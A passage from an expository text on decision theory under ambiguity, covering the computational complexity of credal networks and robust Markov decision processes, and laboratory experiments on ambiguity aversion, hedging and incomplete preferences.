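Modern computers would be faster, but the differences between the rules are still informative. Interval dominance takes little computation to apply once, but it rejects so few partial plans that they become too numerous to handle. E-admissibility takes more computation at each step but leaves less to do later. If the breeder remembers only the current month's test, every rule can be computed within 24 seconds, even with the wider range. A simpler plan may then be more useful to a busy breeder than a complete analysis.

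In a larger problem with eleven yes-or-no decisions, working backwards with the maxmin rule took about 40 seconds and selected a plan with a lower expectation of −55. E-admissibility took about 120 seconds and left one plan, with an expected value of at least 69 under every belief. Applying the maxmin rule at each step instead of to complete plans led to a worse guarantee than was available, which is a good reason not to treat working backwards as a harmless approximation to the rule.

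### Networks of uncertain events

A doctor's model may link dozens of diseases, symptoms and test results. A Bayesian network represents such a model as a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend only on the variables pointing to it. A credal network uses sets of probabilities instead of single values.

The calculation is harder because unknown probabilities multiply each other. Let a be the chance of a disease, b the chance of a positive test if the patient has it, and c the chance of a positive test if not. The probability of a positive test is

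a × b + (1 − a) × c.

If all three are uncertain, the problem is not a linear program. When each has its own range, the smallest and largest values occur at some combination of end points, so checking eight combinations is enough. With 30 such unknowns, there would be over a billion combinations.

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also give efficient methods for a large class of problems for which none are known. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. How hard it is to compute with a credal network depends on the network's shape and on which definition of independence it uses.

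- **Strong independence.** The set is built from beliefs that each treat the relevant variables as independent. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) shows that exact calculation is NP-hard in polytrees, which are networks without loops even if one ignores the direction of the arrows. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) extends this to trees, where each variable has at most one arrow pointing to it, even if no variable has more than three values. With precise probabilities, all of these networks are easy.
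- **Epistemic irrelevance.** Learning one variable leaves the agent's range for another unchanged, although individual beliefs may treat them as dependent. There are efficient methods for trees, but the same paper shows that polytrees are again NP-hard.

The paper also reports an exception for strong independence, where an efficient method for epistemic irrelevance gives the right answer for predictions in a chain of hidden variables with an observation attached to each. For networks of any shape, Kikuti and colleagues report that strong independence leads to problems in the class NP^PP, which theorists believe are harder still.

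Switching to epistemic irrelevance can save time, but it admits more beliefs, so the resulting ranges can be too wide to be useful, as *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) acknowledges. The choice should depend mainly on what the agent knows about the variables.

### Repeated decisions with uncertain transitions

In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between situations over many periods. Its current situation and action determine the probability of each next situation, and rewards count for less the later they arrive. In the robust version, the agent knows only a set of possible values for these probabilities and usually follows the maxmin rule.

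Suppose a machine earns 1 in every period until it breaks. The chance that a working machine survives to the next period is between 0.7 and 0.9, and each period's delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. In the worst case, the value V of a working machine satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × V, so V is about 2.7. In the best case, V is about 5.3.

If the uncertainty is separate for each situation and action, the same idea works for large problems:

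V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × min Σ p(s′) × V(s′)],

where r is the expected reward, γ is the discount (0.9 for the machine), and the minimum is over the transition probabilities allowed for s and a. The agent starts with any guess for V and recalculates the right-hand side until the values settle. If the sets have linear limits, each round requires one small linear program for every combination of situation and action. With γ = 0.9, each round reduces the largest error by at least a tenth. There is always a best policy that takes the same action whenever the agent is in the same situation.

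The method still works if the uncertainty is separate for each situation but not necessarily for each action, although the best policy may then have to randomise. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) develops faster algorithms for this broader class of problems.

Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that the problem is NP-hard without any such separation. Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may depend on the whole history. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that making the set convex doesn't help.

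Recent work has tried to find where the difficulty begins. The original proof uses many conditions to link the transition probabilities. It doesn't cover sets with a single overall limit on how far the probabilities may depart from a reference model, which *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, reports that the problem can be NP-hard even when the uncertainty comes from one shared factor. The difficulty again comes from multiplying unknowns together. If the same unknown distribution w governs every move, and rewards depend on both the old and the new situation, the expected reward for a step contains products of the form w_i × w_j.

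Letting a shared unknown probability differ from branch to branch makes the calculation easier but changes the problem. Kikuti and colleagues compared the two treatments on a version of the choice about whether to look at the coin before buying a bet. E-admissibility permitted three of the twelve plans when E had the same unknown probability in every branch, and eleven when that probability could differ between branches. Hedging is lost in the same way when a maxmin agent enlarges its set of probabilities to keep its plans consistent.

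### Can difficulty cause incomplete preferences?

An agent that runs out of time may be unable to rank two plans even if its beliefs favour one of them. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020) develops a theory in which gaps in preferences come from the complexity of the options rather than a set of beliefs.

In his theory, an agent understands an option well if it judges some sure amount to be exactly as good. His axioms about which options have this property imply that there is a whole number N such that the agent understands an option well exactly when the option has at most N different utility values, ignoring events with probability zero. The agent ranks these simple options by expected utility, using a single probability distribution. It can place a more complex option only between simple options that are never better than it and simple options that are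 never worse.

For example, suppose N is 2 and an option has a utility of 0, 0.4 or 1 in three equally likely states. Its expected utility is about 0.47, but the agent doesn't recognise this.

- The best simple option that never pays more gives 0, 0 and 1, and is worth 1/3.
- The worst simple option that never pays less gives 0.4, 0.4 and 1, and is worth 0.6.

The agent prefers the complex option to a sure 0.3 and prefers a sure 0.7 to the complex option, but it can't rank the option against a sure 0.45. It still couldn't rank them if a small bonus were added, so the small-bonus test doesn't distinguish this kind of gap from one caused by missing evidence. A "cautious" agent completes its preferences by valuing the option at 1/3, and a "reckless" agent does so by valuing it at 0.6.

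Valenzuela-Stookey motivates the axioms with an agent who estimates expected utilities from a limited sample. If an option pays different amounts in two states, replacing both with their average removes some of the sampling error. Options with fewer distinct values are therefore easier to estimate.

Bewley's theory makes almost the opposite predictions. His agent can't rank the simple bet on E against a sure 0.4, but has no trouble with an option that has many payoffs and known odds. In Valenzuela-Stookey's theory, there is a well-understood bet on every event, and the agent has trouble only with options that have too many different payoffs. The theories also differ on mixing. A bet on red and a bet on red or black have two payoffs each, but an even mixture of them has three, so an agent with N = 2 in Valenzuela-Stookey's theory may understand both bets but not the mixture. In Bewley's theory,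 mixing two options with the same third option never removes a preference between them.

The number of payoffs in a bet doesn't measure how long the bet takes to evaluate. A bet with only two payoffs can depend on an event in a network whose probability is NP-hard to calculate, and a computer can easily evaluate a bet with many payoffs if the probabilities are known. Valenzuela-Stookey's theory describes people who find it hard to think about many events at once. Describing agents that run out of time would require a separate theory.

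More time or a better algorithm can settle a comparison that is only hard to compute, but not one that Bewley's theory leaves unranked, because even a perfect calculation would show that the beliefs disagree about which option is better. An agent that can't rank two options should therefore find out which problem it has before doing more computation or gathering more evidence.

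## How people choose in experiments

About half of the people who face an Ellsberg-type choice in the laboratory accept a slightly smaller prize to avoid unknown odds. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, showed 84 people two bags of two poker chips. The known bag held one red chip and one blue chip, while each chip in the unknown bag could be either colour. Participants picked a colour and then a bag, and won if they drew a chip of their colour. The prize was €10 with the known bag and €10.20 with the unknown one, and about 50% chose the known bag.

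No single probability explains that choice. Someone with a single belief thinks at least one colour has a probability of 0.5 or more in the unknown bag, so betting on that colour there offers at least as good a chance of a larger prize. The problem resembles the four-option example without the coin, with the known bag in place of the sure amount. If the probability of red in the unknown bag could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, the rules give these verdicts:

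| Rule | Verdict on the known bag |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility with one probability | Forbids it |
| E-admissibility, with colour and bag as one choice | Forbids it |
| Maximality, without randomising | Permits it |
| Maxmin | Requires it |
| Minimax regret | Requires it |

Suspicion is a less convincing explanation here than in Ellsberg's original problem. The participants chose their own colour, so nobody could have filled the bag to make that colour unlikely. They may still have avoided the unknown bag out of a habit learned elsewhere, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose.

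Ambiguity aversion also depends on the kind of bet. In their 2015 survey of experiments, Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen describe a common pattern in which people avoid ambiguity when a gain is fairly likely or a loss is unlikely, but often prefer it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. The maxmin rule predicts only the avoidance, but alpha-maxmin can produce the whole pattern. Suppose someone with α = 0.7 thinks an ambiguous event could have any probability from 0 to 1. She treats an ambiguous gain like a 30% chance of the gain, so she prefers it to a known 10% chance but not to a known 50% chance. She treats an ambiguous loss like a 70% chance of the loss, so she prefers it to a known 90% chance but not to a known 10% chance.

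Ambiguity may not fully explain even the standard pattern. People make Ellsberg-type choices about as often in a closely related task where models of ambiguity aversion do not predict them.

### Dividing wealth among three assets

A few choices between bags reveal little about which rule a person follows. In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014) collected much more data from each participant. In each of 50 rounds, each of the 154 participants divided a budget among three assets, which paid out in different states. Participants knew that the second state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. Prices changed from round to round, and participants could avoid ambiguity completely by buying equal amounts of the two assets that paid out in the states with unknown probabilities.

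In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these choices without assuming a particular utility function. They scored each person's choices from 0 to 1 by how closely they fitted a theory. Suppose someone buys bundle X when bundle Y would have cost 95% of her budget, and later buys Y when X would have cost 90%. Each purchase suggests she prefers the bundle she bought, so the two purchases conflict. The conflict disappears if the analyst counts only bundles costing less than 95% of her budget as alternatives she rejected, so her score is 0.95. Roughly, she may have wasted up to 5% of her budget through inconsistency.

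Each person received four main scores, for increasingly strict theories:

1. The person has some complete and transitive ranking of the bundles.
2. The ranking also respects the known probabilities and treats the two uncertain assets alike. Many theories with several beliefs fit this description, including maxmin, alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity aversion.
3. The ranking treats all three states as equally likely.
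4. The person maximises expected utility with those equal probabilities.

The third theory, probabilistic sophistication, requires people to assign a single probability to each state but not to maximize expected utility. They may, for example, give extra weight to their lowest payoff, whichever state it occurs in.

Dembo and colleagues also scored a "kinked" model, which is alpha-maxmin applied to this problem. It gives the two uncertain assets a total weight of 2/3. A share α of this weight goes to whichever pays less, and the rest goes to the other. With α = 1/2, the model is the same as expected utility with equal probabilities.

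| Theory | Score above 0.85 | Score above 0.90 | Score above 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Single probability | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Kinked model | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Better of the last two for each person | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Any ranking of the second kind | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

The kinked model fitted 66 people (42.9%) better, the single-probability theory fitted 69 (44.8%) better, and the two tied for the other 19. The 69 can't all be counted as maximising expected utility, because the single-probability theory is looser than expected utility and fitted many of them noticeably better. For just over half of all participants, the better-fitting of the two theories reduced the apparent waste by more than 2.5% of the budget compared with expected utility.

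Some participants clearly disliked ambiguity. One bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain assets in almost every round, whatever their prices. That person's score was 0.66 for expected utility, 0.85 for the kinked model and 0.93 for the second theory.

A looser theory always fits at least as well as a stricter one it contains, so Dembo and colleagues checked whether the extra freedom alone could explain the improvement. They simulated people who treated the three states as equally likely but made random errors. Allowing several beliefs improved the fit much less for the simulated people than for real participants with similar scores. They also compared the real participants with 168 people who knew that each state had a probability of 1/3. Expected utility fitted both groups about equally well, so ambiguity did not make people noticeably less consistent with it.

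On average, the best-fitting α was just above one half, and nearly everyone's was below 0.65. This is strong evidence against a maxmin rule that treats every division of the 2/3 as plausible (α = 1), but not against maxmin with a narrower set. With α = 0.55, the lower-paying uncertain asset gets a weight of about 0.37 and the other gets 0.30. A plain maxmin agent whose probabilities for each uncertain state run from 0.30 to 0.37 would make the same choices.

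Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model, because its predictions depend on several unobserved functions at once. Another experiment was designed to distinguish the smooth model from alpha-maxmin. Among people who responded to ambiguity, the smooth model generally fitted their choices better than alpha-maxmin did, especially for those who disliked ambiguity.

### Telling incomparability from indifference

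A single forced choice doesn't show whether someone preferred an option, was indifferent or could not decide, so experimenters testing the unanimity rule have given people other ways to respond.

One way to test whether people's preferences are incomplete is to let them postpone a choice. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let participants do this at a small cost, and concluded that their preferences were "significantly incomplete". An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, so this method separates indecision from indifference. But someone with complete preferences may also pay to keep her options open if she thinks her tastes could change or expects to learn more about them. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, made a similar objection and tried a different method.

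The participants made 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls. Each person first picked red or black as the winning colour, and drawing a ball of that colour would pay €15. Over the 21 choices, the first urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while the second urn held the same unknown mixture. In each choice, participants could take either urn or select "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the decision to a fair random device.

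This works like a series of small-bonus tests. Each step changes the chance of winning with the first urn by five percentage points, so someone who values the unknown urn at a definite chance of winning can be indifferent at most once. About half of the participants chose the random device several times, which the unanimity rule allows. Under that rule, someone who thinks the unknown urn offers a chance of winning between 25% and 75% cannot rank it against known chances from 30% to 70%, which cover nine of the 21 choices. The maxmin rule does not explain the repeated choices of the random device, because mixing an ambiguous bet with a bet at known odds provides no hedge.

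Perhaps people just treated small differences as unimportant. To check this, Cettolin and Riedl had people choose between gambles with known odds and a sure payment. Hardly anyone used the random device more than once.

People might also have shown this pattern because they like to randomise. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate this explanation from incompleteness. Of the people who showed the original pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The rest fitted both descriptions. If these shares carry over to the original sample, incompleteness alone explains the choices of about a quarter of all participants.

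Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022) reports an online experiment in which 639 participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it was not. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know.

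Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's answers to predict which of two other gambles she would prefer, and some participants received the gamble predicted for them. The prediction ignored every "I don't know", so people had a reason to give that answer when they thought their choice would be a poor guide for the prediction. If people had instead been paid according to a random choice whenever they answered "I don't know", those who like to randomise might have given that answer for that reason.

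In total, 39% gave this answer at least once, but they did so in only about 7% of their comparisons. Across all participants, the figure was about 3%. Several checks suggest that people distinguished it from indifference:

- When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% answered that they didn't know.
- People reported indifference mostly between similar gambles, and inability to rank mostly between gambles with very different payoffs.
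- In a separate group of 200 people, 36% could not rank two gambles when the experimenters withheld part of the payoffs, and about half could not rank two gambles with deliberately complicated payoffs.

This is probably the clearest separation of the two attitudes, but it depends on participants trusting a prediction method that most of them never read about in detail.

The results are less favourable to the idea that these gaps come from sets of beliefs. Among people who were unsure of the probability of a verb, 43% said they could not rank some pair, compared with 36% of those who were sure. People with wider ranges of probabilities did not report this more often. Nielsen and Rigotti gave the probabilities to two further groups of about 150 people each, and 37% still could not rank some pair. They concluded that most of the gaps came from people's uncertainty about their own tastes, such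 as how much risk they were willing to take.

In Cettolin and Riedl's main experiment, every urn offered the same two prizes, so tastes for money could hardly affect people's choices. This makes it a better test of indecision about beliefs. In Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles, people had to trade a larger payoff in one state against a smaller one in the other, which leaves more room for indecision about tastes. The experiments therefore show that both kinds of indecision may exist, but not which is more common outside the laboratory.

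How often people seem indecisive also depends heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti report that about 10% of participants showed indecision in experiments by Michèle Cohen and colleagues, where participants could answer "I do not know" and the experimenter would then choose for them. When Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues let people pay to delay choosing a headset, 35% did so. When Robin Cubitt and colleagues required an answer but let people mark the choices they were unsure about, 87% reported being unsure at least once.

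People may also be indecisive without knowing it. Nielsen and Rigotti asked each participant to compare the same pairs with only two possible answers, one for each gamble. These forced choices contradicted 14% of the strict preferences that participants stated when they had all four answers. If any such reversal counted as a sign of incompleteness, 98% of participants would have incomplete preferences. That criterion seems too loose, because ordinary mistakes can also cause reversals. If each of 50 answers had a 6% chance of being reversed by accident, about 95% of people would reverse at least one.

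The same problem affects the portfolio data. Dembo and colleagues read conflicts between pairs of purchases as a failure of completeness, but a conflict caused by a careless purchase would look the same. Nielsen and Rigotti provide better evidence of incompleteness. The pairs that some of their participants could not rank were largely the pairs on which others reversed themselves, with a correlation of about 0.8.

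Inertia has received less attention. In a 2017 experiment by Santiago Sautua, participants chose between two gambles, one of which was the status quo. He found considerable inertia and attributed it about equally to indecision caused by ambiguity, which is Bewley's explanation, and to a wish to avoid regret.

### Do people use a coin as a hedge?

If people dislike ambiguity and understand hedging, they should value a coin flip that removes the ambiguity. Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler tested this in 2011 and found no positive link between disliking ambiguity and wanting to randomise. A noticeable number of ambiguity-averse participants even seemed to dislike randomising. This counts against the uncertainty-aversion axiom as a description of people, at least if they think of the state as settled before the coin is flipped. Someone who thinks of the coin as flipped first gets no benefit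 from it, because they still face an ambiguous bet whichever way it lands.

The experimenter may also introduce a coin flip by accident through the payment method. To measure ambiguity attitudes precisely, researchers usually ask many questions and pay for one at random. Suppose a participant bets on red in one question and on blue in another, and chooses the unknown bag both times. If each question has a 50% chance of being the one paid, she has a 50% chance of winning whichever chip comes out. Choosing the known bag twice gives the same chance, but in Baillon and colleagues' experiment the prize for the unknown bag was €0.20 larger, so the unknown bag is the better choice. A person who dislikes ambiguity but treats the experiment as one large decision will therefore look as if she doesn't mind it.

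Baillon and colleagues measured this effect by asking several questions of 350 other people, split into four groups. Only 25% to 29% consistently chose the known bag in the two main questions, compared with about 50% of those who made a single choice. This suggests that about half of the people who dislike ambiguity combined the questions into one decision, and the other half considered each separately.

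The order of events made little difference. In two groups, participants drew a sealed envelope before answering, and it contained the question that would count. In the other two, a randomly selected participant drew the chips and then rolled a die to select the question. If people had evaluated the random selection first, the envelope would have removed the hedge, and more would have chosen the known bag.

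A follow-up experiment tested whether people hedge mentally by picking a colour at random, as Raiffa suggested. Such a hedge should work if the bag is already full, but not if someone fills it after seeing the choice. The timing had no detectable effect on people who made a single choice, so there was no sign of mental randomising. In the groups with several questions, the random selection still reduced apparent ambiguity aversion even when someone filled the bag afterwards. The models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, which make the value of randomising depend on this order, do not predict that result.

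Asking a single question avoids the accidental hedge but shows only whether someone is ambiguity averse, while asking many questions measures how strongly but may underestimate it. Hedging is probably less of a problem in the portfolio experiment, where participants faced 50 different budgets one at a time and could not easily coordinate their purchases. It also seems limited in Cettolin and Riedl's main experiment, because each person kept the same winning colour throughout and so could not offset a bet on red with one on black.

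### From behaviour to advice

A choice can be common without being a good one. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants failed to rank one gamble above another 11% of the time when it paid more in both states, but that is not a reason to accept less money. Similarly, if half of a sample is ambiguity averse and half is not, this does not show whether it is rational to use the maxmin rule or a single probability.

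How people choose matters more when an argument relies on it. Ellsberg's choices are a reason to take sets of beliefs seriously partly because thoughtful people make them and stand by them. That reason becomes weaker if people make the same choices in tasks where ambiguity cannot explain them. Asking participants to reconsider their choices after hearing the arguments on both sides would be more informative than counting first answers, though bad arguments can also persuade people.

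People can also make the same choices for different reasons. The person with α = 0.55 who considers every division of the 2/3 and the maxmin agent with a narrow range behave identically in the portfolio experiment. But if both learn that each uncertain state has a probability of at least 0.30, the first becomes almost indifferent to ambiguity, while the second doesn't change. An adviser who knew only their earlier choices could not predict this difference.

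Experiments can still help an adviser decide which choices to rely on. Cailloux and Destercke report that a stated preference can reverse when only the description of the options changes, which makes it a poor guide. Letting people say they have no clear preference seems to make the preferences they do state more consistent. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 4.0% of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences when people could answer that they were indifferent or didn't know.

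It also helps to know why someone is undecided. A patient who is unsure how likely a treatment is to work may benefit from a better estimate, but a more precise success rate will probably not help her choose if she doesn't know how much she would mind its side effects.
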